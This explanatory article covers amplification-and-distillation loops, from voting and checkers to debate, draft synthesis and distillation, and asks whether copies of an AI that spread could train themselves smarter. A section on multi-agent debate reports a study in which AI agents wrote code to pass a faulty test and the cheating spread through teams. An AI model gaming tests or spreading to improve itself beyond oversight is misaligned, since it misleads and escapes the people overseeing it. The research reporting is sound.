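# Amplification and distillation loops: turning many copies of an AI into a smarter AI

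## How a greater number of copies differs from a smarter system

An amplification and distillation loop is a method of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model on its own best answers. Combining many uses of the model according to a rule gives a better answer than a single use. Training then adjusts the model until a single use gives roughly that answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that reached superhuman play at the board game Go in 2017.

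Having more copies of an AI system is different from having a smarter system. People can easily confuse the two when they consider whether an AI that spreads could use the loop to improve. Software is easy to copy, so if a group of copies could train itself into something smarter than any of its members, an AI that multiplied across many computers would seem to have found a way to improve as well.

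### Weights, copies and calls

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a trillion weights as a rough figure for a language model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

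Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Each complete run, from input to output, is a call. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible outputs in a given situation. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem correctly with probability 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.7 thinly over many different wrong answers. A thousand calls will produce about three hundred right answers, but the thousandth call is no more likely to be right than the first, because the policy hasn't changed.

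Training permanently changes a model's policy. In its basic form, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with a human-written text and shifts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. Running the finished model, which is called inference, doesn't change the weights. A running copy can still do better at a job as its input fills up with notes, search results or earlier attempts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes useful material of this kind as a potent way to improve a model's capabilities, but a fresh copy without it starts from the old level.

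In Ord's simple account, the initial training takes computing in proportion to N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Answering questions takes computing in proportion to N × I × d, where I is the number of tokens per answer and d is the number of answers. If N is a trillion, D is ten trillion and I is a thousand, answering uses more computing than the initial training only after ten billion answers. Because each answer takes so little computing compared with training, a company with enough chips to train a leading model can then use them to run a great many copies of it. In 2024, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the number of copies in the millions.

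A copy is one running instance of a model, with the same weights as every other copy. Genewein and colleagues count lossless copying among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. An operator can duplicate an AI system's accumulated memory as well as its program, and can start, halt and resume instances at will. They also calculate that if computing and efficiency keep growing at recent rates for another decade, then for each instance that can run today, there could hypothetically be more instances than there are people, though larger models would use up part of the gain. They add that running more instances of the same system would not make the individual model more intelligent.

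### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind might far exceed a human one. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any present system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

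*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of speed superintelligence, a computer emulation of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Nothing that exists meets Bostrom's bar for collective superintelligence, but a large company comes closest. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of a firm that can design every part of a smartphone because the work divides into human-sized pieces. However, no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. The same article illustrates quality with Einstein's theory of general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent. That is a judgement about history that nobody can test, but it conveys what numbers alone might lack.

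Running a thousand copies of an AI model at first increases only collective intelligence. Each copy has the same speed and policy as before, so any one of them working alone would perform exactly as the original did. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes with specialisation. Copies supply plenty of parallel work but may lack that diversity. When Genewein and colleagues wrote in June 2026, it was still an open research question how much a group of near-identical language models could gain from working together, even with different instructions for each.

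Bostrom thought that any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the others, according to *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's guide for a reading group on his book. For example, a large enough group of human or AI engineers might design a better mind. The amplification and distillation loop would be a much more direct way to turn many copies into a smarter model, because the group would only have to produce good answers to train on, without discovering anything about how AI works. "Smarter" also has a more modest meaning here than in Bostrom's scheme. It means that a single call to the model gives better output with the same compute.

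### A thousand copies, or one copy a thousand times

The number of calls to the model determines how much output amplification has to work with, and running more copies in parallel only produces that output sooner. If a call takes one minute, a thousand machines can make a thousand calls in a minute. One machine can make the same calls in turn, store the outputs, and finish in just under seventeen hours. The answers come from the same policy in both cases, so the rule that combines them receives the same kind of input. Apart from practical overheads, one copy called a thousand times can therefore replace a thousand copies called once each, using the same amount of computation.

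One copy with enough time can always do the work of a group, but using a group doesn't always save time. For example, a thousand machines can't finish a proof any faster than one if every step builds on the one before. According to Grace, a group of minds of any kind needs a task that it can split into parallel parts, while a single fast mind does not. The group also tends to lose more to communication and can't finish any one part as quickly. In her example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would.

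She also argues that a single fast system could take different approaches at different times, in response to the objection that a group brings together different knowledge and approaches. This is even more plausible for copies of one model, since they all had the same training. Their outputs vary because tokens are sampled at random and because each copy may have different input, and one copy making several attempts in turn can use both sources of variety.

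Extra calls use compute however they are arranged. Ord notes that if each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks. Hardware that could run a million copies might answer a million questions with one call each, or ten thousand with a hundred calls each. With a fixed stock of chips, using more calls to get better answers means answering fewer questions, at least until training changes the model.

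### The loop

Amplification combines many calls to the starting model, M0, to get a better output than one call gives. The rule for combining them is called the aggregation. A simple vote would work for the arithmetic problem above. The right answer has probability 0.3 and the wrong answers are spread across many values, so after a thousand calls the right answer is almost certain to be the most common.

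Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), described alternatives to voting in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). A model can break a question into pieces and answer each piece in a separate call, which suits a group of copies. It can also revise a page of working notes repeatedly, in effect thinking for longer, which one copy can do by itself.

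The amplified M0 gives better answers but needs a thousand calls for each one. The next step, distillation, greatly reduces the number of calls. A developer collects many problems together with the amplified answers, and trains a model, M1, to give those answers directly. M1 may be M0 after further training, as it was in Go. On the arithmetic problem, the probability of a right answer might rise from 0.3 to 0.8 (an invented figure). M1 would then be somewhat less accurate than the vote, but it would need one call instead of a thousand. The developer needs to amplify M0 only during training, and every copy of M1 run afterwards benefits.

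A round consists of one amplification step followed by one distillation step. In the next round, the developer amplifies M1. If a thousand calls to M1 give better answers than one call, the developer can train on those answers to produce M2. Ord suggests in the Forethought essay that, for a language model, M0 could be an ordinary chatbot model, the amplified M0 could be the same model reasoning at length before it answers, and M1 would learn to reach the final answer without the intervening steps.

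Christiano compares the process to chasing a moving target, since every improvement in the model also improves the amplified system that uses it. He expects the process to converge on a fixed point, where the amplified system gives the same answers as the model alone. It can stall earlier if the model can no longer learn to match its amplified version.

### From spreading to self-improvement

Replication is an AI system's making further running copies of itself, with no change to the weights. Recursive self-improvement is improvement by an AI of its own abilities, where each gain helps to produce the next. By definition, then, replication alone improves no copy. An argument with five premises would connect the two:

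1. A group of copies answers better than one copy.
2. Training can teach one model to give the group's answers alone.
3. Repeating the step brings further gains.
4. More copies make the gains larger or faster.
5. Copies that have spread have the means to run the loop.

If all five hold, spreading is itself a route to self-improvement.

Whether a group answers better than one copy depends on how it resolves disagreements. The vote on the arithmetic problem worked because the wrong answers differed from one another. If a single wrong answer had had probability 0.4, a vote over a thousand calls would almost certainly have chosen it. The question for amplification is therefore which tasks allow a rule or outside check to distinguish better answers from worse ones. For distillation, the questions are how much of the group's advantage a single call can retain, and whether the trained model has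 learned a skill or only the answers to its training problems.

Even if amplification and distillation each work once, repeating them helps only if each round leaves room for the next to improve the model. It is not obvious where the additional ability comes from when a model learns from itself, or what happens to mistakes that get into the training data.

Extra machines finish independent calls sooner, but it is unclear whether they also raise the level at which the loop stops or only let it reach the same level earlier. A copy on someone else's computer can make calls for as long as it keeps running, but distillation is training. It requires hardware that can update the weights as well as run them, a way to gather the answers in one place, and a way to send the new weights back to the copies. The last premise depends on which of these resources copies that have spread would actually have,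 and for how long.

The name is also disputed. Ord writes that the loop would "arguably" be a form of recursive self-improvement, and someone could accept all five premises and still object to the term. The first three premises do not involve spreading. They could all be true if a developer ran the loop in a single data centre, on a model that had never left it.

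## How a group of copies can answer better than one

A group of copies answers better than one copy on many tasks, but the size of the gain depends far more on how their answers are combined than on the number of copies. Suppose that 60% of the questions in a test are easy for a model and 40% are misleading. Each copy answers an easy question correctly 70% of the time. On a misleading question, it gives one particular wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer only 30% of the time. A single copy that answers each question once will score 54% on average (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3).

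If 60% of the questions on a test are easy and the other 40% are misleading, meaning that the most common answer is wrong, a vote among an unlimited number of copies scores 60%, because it gets only the easy questions right. A perfect checker picks out a right answer whenever at least one copy gives one. With ten copies, that happens for almost all the easy questions and 97% of the misleading ones. Ten copies with a perfect checker therefore score about 99%, far more than a million copies with a vote.

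### Selection by a checker

A checker may be the rules of a game, a set of software tests, a program that verifies proofs, or a model trained to score answers. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty attempts. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of n attempts is right, which equals the score the model would get if a perfect checker picked from its n answers.

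*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts. One of its benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports in which a fix counts as correct if it passes the software project's tests. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both stronger models, and cost less than a third as much.

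The 56% figure depends on already having the right tests, because the same tests selected and graded the fixes. A programmer facing a new bug may have no such tests. Selection also works only if the model is right at least occasionally. On a set of competitive programming problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of a small Google model from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts.

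The formula for coverage gives too high a figure if p is an average over problems of different difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a test on each attempt, and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, for which the formula gives a coverage of 92% after fifty attempts, but the actual coverage is about 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that any such variation in difficulty makes coverage lower than the formula gives for the average.

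For essays, designs and research plans, there are better and worse outputs rather than right and wrong ones. Best-of-n means drawing n outputs and keeping the one the checker scores highest. Suppose that the quality of the outputs follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the checker ranks them perfectly. A calculation then gives the expected quality of the best output, in standard deviations above the model's average:

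| Number of draws | Expected best |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

If the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, the best answer improves very slowly as the number of attempts grows. On an exam with an average mark of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten attempts would get about 65 and the best of ten thousand about 89. Raising the best mark by another 10 would take about a million attempts in total. Extra attempts help more if the model occasionally produces something far better than a bell curve would predict.

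These figures also assume that the checker makes no mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes how adding AI judges can make a group more likely to accept a wrong answer if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

### Majority vote

A vote needs no checker. The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical argument for voting, his jury theorem, in 1785. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets it out, an odd number of people vote independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The gains can be large even for a small group. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), if fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8%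 of the time, with ties broken at random.

Self-consistency, a technique for language models that became popular after a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, uses the same idea. A program samples several chains of reasoning from one model and returns the most common final answer. As with the earlier arithmetic problem, this works well when the wrong answers differ from one another.

Copies of one model are independent only in a narrow sense. Bay and Yearick measured almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem, but the copies share a policy, so a question that misleads one misleads the rest. The model in the opening example is right 54% of the time on average. Independent voters who each had a 54% chance of being right on every question would approach a perfect score as their number grew, but the copies can't get past 60%.

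Bay and Yearick describe this limit in general terms. A vote converges on the model's most common answer, so its score approaches the share of questions where that answer is right. They estimate that the vote settles within a few dozen draws. After that, if the winning answer is wrong, more draws only make it more certain to win. Brown and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They tested a small Llama 3 model on the MATH set of mathematics problems and raised the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the score from choosing an answer by vote or with a trained scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

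More accurate models have a smaller gap between how often the majority vote is right and how often at least one response is right, but the gap remains. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports on three models that each answered 150 questions sixteen times. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the sixteen responses was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect checker could have picked the right answer in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. In the other 57%, no method of selection could have helped because all sixteen responses were wrong.

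Reasoning at length before answering changes how a model's errors are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. Across five tests and both sizes, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Matching errors make voting less accurate, but reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the sampled answers were right, by a factor of 2.7 on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which the model showed more confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, test and model reliably beat a plain vote.

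Using different models instead of copies may not restore the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. If the models had erred independently, a vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

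Kohli expressed the loss with a formula from survey statistics, in which n voters are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With nine voters and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6. The comparison with the best model is somewhat harsh, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best. The average member of the panel scored about 67.5%, so voting added a few points.

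*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that a vote among fifteen models scored lower on a multiple-choice test than the best single model, 84.3% to 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen random guesses would include the right answer about as often if each question had four options.

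*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more closely correlated errors. If so, finding independent voters becomes harder as models improve. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that larger groups bring diminishing returns even when their members are different models, and that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helps.

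### Discussion among copies

Copies can also debate. Typically, each copy answers separately, then reads the others' answers and revises its own for a fixed number of rounds, after which the group votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of the discussion from the effect of the vote by running groups of five copies on seven tests and comparing the result after debate with a vote on the copies' initial answers. With a small Qwen model, one copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and the vote without debate 76.9%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Longer debates mostly did worse than short ones.

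Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model of debate, each agent keeps a tally of support for every possible answer and picks one with probability proportional to its support. It then adds its neighbours' answers to the tally and picks again. If the right answer starts with 60% of the support, then on average 60% of the neighbours' answers will be right, so adding them leaves the expected support at 60%, even though individual debates drift towards or away from the right answer.

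The weak point of this proof is that it treats every message as a vote and ignores the argument in it. An agent that could tell a sound argument from an unsound one would shift towards the truth more often than away from it. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones. Whether copies can do this without help depends on how much better they are at judging an answer than at producing one.

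Discussion can also remove the disagreement that would have warned of an error. In an experiment in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), five copies of a small Llama model debated 250 multiple-choice questions. All five ended up agreeing on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered separately. Debate scored 56.7% overall, while a vote over sixteen separate answers used fewer tokens and scored 58.1%, though a difference in scores that small could be due to chance.

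Bad methods can spread through a group the same way bad answers do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents built on six leading models. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. An agent could either report the fault or break its instructions and write code designed to pass the faulty test.

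When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the cheat first spread, while on a second problem none did. The spread also depended on the model and on what else the agents read. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In small teams of the OpenAI model, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one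 warning from an honest agent and 2 after two warnings.

In amplification, a faulty checker can do more harm when the copies communicate. If they share their work, one copy's discovery of a flaw in the checker can be enough for the whole group, whereas copies working separately would each have to find a flaw themselves.

### Synthesis of many drafts

In synthesis, a copy reads several drafts and writes a new answer. It can reuse any correct steps in a draft that reached the wrong conclusion, whereas voting and selection throw those steps away. Synthesis also suits tasks such as programming, where a simple vote doesn't work because two correct answers are rarely identical.

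*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that uses one model and no outside checker. The model first writes sixteen drafts. For each draft in the next generation, the model receives the question and four randomly chosen drafts, with an instruction to write a better solution. After ten such steps, the program picks one of the final drafts at random. The results below are the percentages of problems solved by a small Qwen model with four billion weights.

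| Test | One call | Vote | Recursive synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 43.9 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 27.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming) | 49.6 | – | 56.7 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

Voting and synthesis used the same number of model calls, but synthesis also required the model to read the drafts, so it probably used more computing. Each mathematics test has only thirty problems, and synthesis led by between one and two problems on AIME-25 and by nearly four on HMMT-25. It did not beat the vote on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test mainly of factual recall, where a model that doesn't know a fact has little to gain from reading its own drafts.

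Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the drafts, also appeared to limit the method. On the mathematics tests, coverage stayed fairly stable from step to step, while the average accuracy of the drafts climbed towards it. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from the copies checking their own work reasonably well and spreading right answers that some draft already contained.

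Training can make a model better at combining drafts. In *PaCoRe*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an eight-billion-weight model difficult problems, each with 16 to 24 drafts by its own earlier version. They chose problems on which most of the drafts were wrong, so that copying the most common answer would usually fail, and rewarded the model for correct final answers. On the 2025 HMMT problems, the earlier version scored 75.4% with one call and 84.7% with a vote over 256 calls. The trained model wrote 32 drafts, combined them into four and then into one, and scored 94.5% using about a seventh as many tokens as the vote. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, scored 93.2% with one call.

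The trained model had different weights and may also have become better at mathematics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthesis from that of voting. It does show that useful synthesis isn't automatic. On programming problems, the earlier version tended to ignore the drafts and start again, and it gained little from having more of them. During training, the model also became more likely to reach a right answer when every draft was wrong, which selection and voting can never do. Some of those answers may have been new solutions that didn't draw on the drafts, but they still show that a system that can write new answers isn't strictly limited by coverage.

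### Teams and single agents at equal compute

A group usually beats a single call partly because it uses more computing. To test whether the communication itself helps, researchers give a single agent the same computing budget as a team, so that the experiments compare ways of organising calls.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent, reasoning in one uninterrupted chain, with five kinds of team, including debates and groups in which a planner hands out the steps. The questions required linking several facts, and both sides had the same budget of thinking tokens (tokens spent on reasoning before the final answer). The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning.

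Tran and Kiela's explanation comes from information theory. Messages between agents summarize what the sender read, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the original material did. An ideal reader of all the material would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. But real models can lose track of relevant facts in a long or confusing input. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive in those conditions, because dividing the material can make each part easier to use.

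Teams might also help when their members have different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by splitting the evidence for each question among five copies of the small Llama model, so that they could find the right answer only by combining it. Debate scored 18.2% and voting without discussion scored 7.7%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. One copy with all the evidence scored 92.5% in a single call. The copies in the team seldom shared all their evidence. A stronger model might do so more reliably, but there would still be no benefit to splitting up evidence that fits comfortably in one input.

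Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected results from nine studies of agent teams, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the team's lead disappeared when the single model could also generate several answers and combine them without discussion. Across all the comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than the single model and did not score higher in 74% of cases. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of the case for teams, so these averages don't describe the whole field.

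Tasks that divide well can give a very different result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched computing. On financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Teams without a central check also let far more errors through to the final result than teams with a coordinator.

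Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task, though their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. If the pattern holds more widely, such teams would contribute less to amplification on the same tasks as the AI improved, and the developer would have to keep finding harder tasks.

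## Distillation: training one model to give the group's answer

Training can give a single call most of a stronger system's advantage on some tasks, including competition mathematics. It works less well when the answer takes more steps than fit in one call, or when nothing in the question helps to predict the answer. In distillation, the system that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. In the loop described earlier, the teacher is a group of copies of a model, and the student starts as another copy.

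### The training step

Once the developer has recorded the group's answers to questions of the kind the finished model will face, a program calculates how probable each answer is under the student's policy, and adjusts the weights to make it more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, it is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

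where p is the probability the student gives to each token after the question and all the tokens before it. The sum in brackets is the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. If the student gives the group's answer with probability 0.3, the loss is 1.20 (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. When the group itself varies, giving one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, the student gets the lowest average loss by matching those proportions.

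The developer also has to decide what to record. After a vote on a mathematics problem, the developer could record only the winning number, or the full reasoning of one copy that reached it. A student trained only on the number has to learn to produce it without the reasoning, which is much harder.

Distillation can save many model calls. Suppose the group uses a thousand calls per question and the developer records answers to 10,000 questions, for a total of ten million calls. Every question that the student later answers with one call saves 999, so the savings match the group's ten million calls after about 10,000 further questions. This count leaves out the compute used to train the student.

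### Imitation and on-policy distillation

A student trained only on the teacher's answers isn't trained to continue after a mistake the teacher would never make. When it later answers by itself, it may make such a mistake partway through, and errors can then build on one another.

On-policy distillation deals with this problem by having the student write the answers during training. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, describe the procedure. The student answers a question, and the teacher then reads the student's text and computes, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token. The loss adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

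loss = average over the student's answers of Σ_t D(student's probabilities at t, teacher's probabilities at t)

Here D is a measure of difference. The student gets a correction at every token, in the situations it actually gets into. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, often gives only one reward for an answer of thousands of tokens.

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It has two versions. If T is the teacher's probability for each possible output and S is the student's, forward KL is the sum of T × log(T/S), and reverse KL is the sum of S × log(S/T). Forward KL gives most weight to outputs that the teacher often produces, and reverse KL to outputs that the student often produces. A question with two possible answers, A and B,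 shows the effect:

| Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | A 99%, B 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| A 99%, B 1% | A 50%, B 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL is high in the first row because the student almost never gives an answer that the teacher often gives. In the second row, reverse KL is high because the student often gives an answer that the teacher almost never gives. Training on the teacher's recorded answers with the cross-entropy loss amounts to minimising forward KL. On-policy distillation commonly uses reverse KL, as Yu and colleagues do.

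Forward and reverse KL would give the same result if the student could match the teacher exactly. When it can't, forward KL tends to make the student cover everything the teacher does, including things the student does badly, while reverse KL favours doing a narrower range well. That narrowing might hurt the next round of the loop, because choosing among many attempts only helps if the attempts differ.

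On-policy distillation also needs a teacher that gives probabilities for the next token of a half-finished answer. A single model does this, but a vote among a thousand copies produces only a final answer. The direct way to distil a vote is therefore to train a model to imitate recorded answers.

### How much of the advantage a single call keeps

Yu and colleagues compared imitation with on-policy distillation using Qwen3 models. The teacher had four billion weights and had become much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The student had eight billion weights and no such training. On four sets of competition problems, the student averaged 17.0% before distillation and the teacher 48.8%. Imitation raised the student's average to 45.7%, closing 90% of the gap, and on-policy distillation raised it to 46.5%, closing 93%.

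In programming, the student gained less of the teacher's advantage. The student started at 57.6% and the teacher scored 61.5%, but imitation raised the student only to 59.7% and on-policy distillation only to 58.7%. The student had twice as many weights as the teacher, so it probably didn't fall short for lack of weights.

The same researchers also built a teacher that was better than any of its parts. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token before it computes probabilities. At every token, the researchers added the change that reinforcement learning had made in the small model's scores to the scores of the original eight-billion-weight model. A student trained on this combination reached 51.8% in mathematics, three points above the small teacher. In another test, they added the difference between the scores of two ordinary models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion weights.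 The student rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, although both models were weaker than the student was before this training.

This is close to distilling a group, since the teacher runs three models at once and combines their outputs. But the method depends on differences between the models, and identical copies given the same input produce identical scores. Yu and colleagues also got an improvement from one small model run twice, once with a correct hint about the problem and once with a wrong one. So the method can work with copies of one model if their inputs differ, but writing these hints requires someone to know the correct solution already.

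Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Teacher Within*, made a model its own teacher by letting it use more computation per token. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. One of their models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, normally uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. The researchers made a second version that used all 128, but at first it did worse than the original because the experts had never trained to work together. They repaired it with on-policy distillation from the original, then improved it with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Finally, they distilled the improved 128-expert version back into the original, which still used 8 experts per token.

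The table gives average mathematics scores for the four models tested. The second column gives the scores from reinforcement learning applied directly to the original model for the same total training time.

| Model | Original | Reinforcement learning only | Expanded teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 13.6 | 16.2 | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 32.5 | 34.9 | 35.3 | 36.2 |
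| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.6 | 53.3 | 59.7 | 59.8 |

Each student matched or slightly beat its teacher while using far fewer experts. Part of the reason is that Chen and colleagues rewarded the student for moving somewhat further than the teacher in the direction in which the teacher differed from the original model. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the Qwen student scored 57.5, which gave it 90% of the teacher's gain. When it imitated the teacher's correct answers, it scored 56.5, or 86% of the gain. A search of the training data found no near-duplicates of the competition problems in the test, so the students had learned more than the answers to their training questions.

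The extra experts account for only part of the improvement. After the repair, the 128-expert version of Qwen scored 37.6, the same as the original, even with sixteen times as many experts. It scored higher than the original only after reinforcement learning added information about which answers were right. The extra experts did help at that stage, because a teacher given the same kind of reinforcement learning with only 8 experts produced a student that scored 53.1 instead of 59.8.

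Distillation can also combine several teachers into one student. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained two versions of its Beam model, one specialised in programming, mathematics and using software tools, and the other in conversation, safety and following instructions. A student first trained on both specialists' data, including answers sampled from each. After this imitation stage, the student still didn't match both teachers, so Reflection switched to on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Each training step used 4,096 of the student's answers, and a teacher suited to the task supplied probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, with no other reward.

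The merged student scored 67.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 62.2% for the first specialist. On a banking customer-service test it scored 35.1%, compared with 26.0% for the second. Its scores fell from 43.4% to 40.2% on DeepSWE, another programming test, and from 97.3% to 96.9% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. The two specialists never worked on a question together, so these results measure the merging of skills, not how well one model could learn to reproduce a discussion or a division of labour among agents.

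Reflection also checked whether the student had combined the two sets of skills or merely switched between them according to the prompt's style. Placing hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations caused no significant drop in performance. But models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the conversational teacher.

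### What a single call cannot reproduce

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so the number of tokens in a call limits how much computation the call can do. Suppose a group multiplies two twenty-digit numbers by having copies compute the partial products and add them up. The student can learn this method if it may write out the same steps. If it has to give the product immediately, it must choose the first digit without writing out any steps. Training might teach it to estimate the leading digits well, but is unlikely to make it reliably get the whole product right.

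Some of the group's advantage may also be impossible to learn. A thousand copies can open a combination lock by trying a thousand codes. If the codes are random, a student trained on the codes of ten thousand opened locks will be no better at guessing the next one. Most real problems are partly learnable. Searching for a proof involves trial and error, but successful proofs have features in common, so a model can learn which steps to try first. The student then needs fewer attempts but may still benefit from search, as AlphaGo Zero's trained network did.

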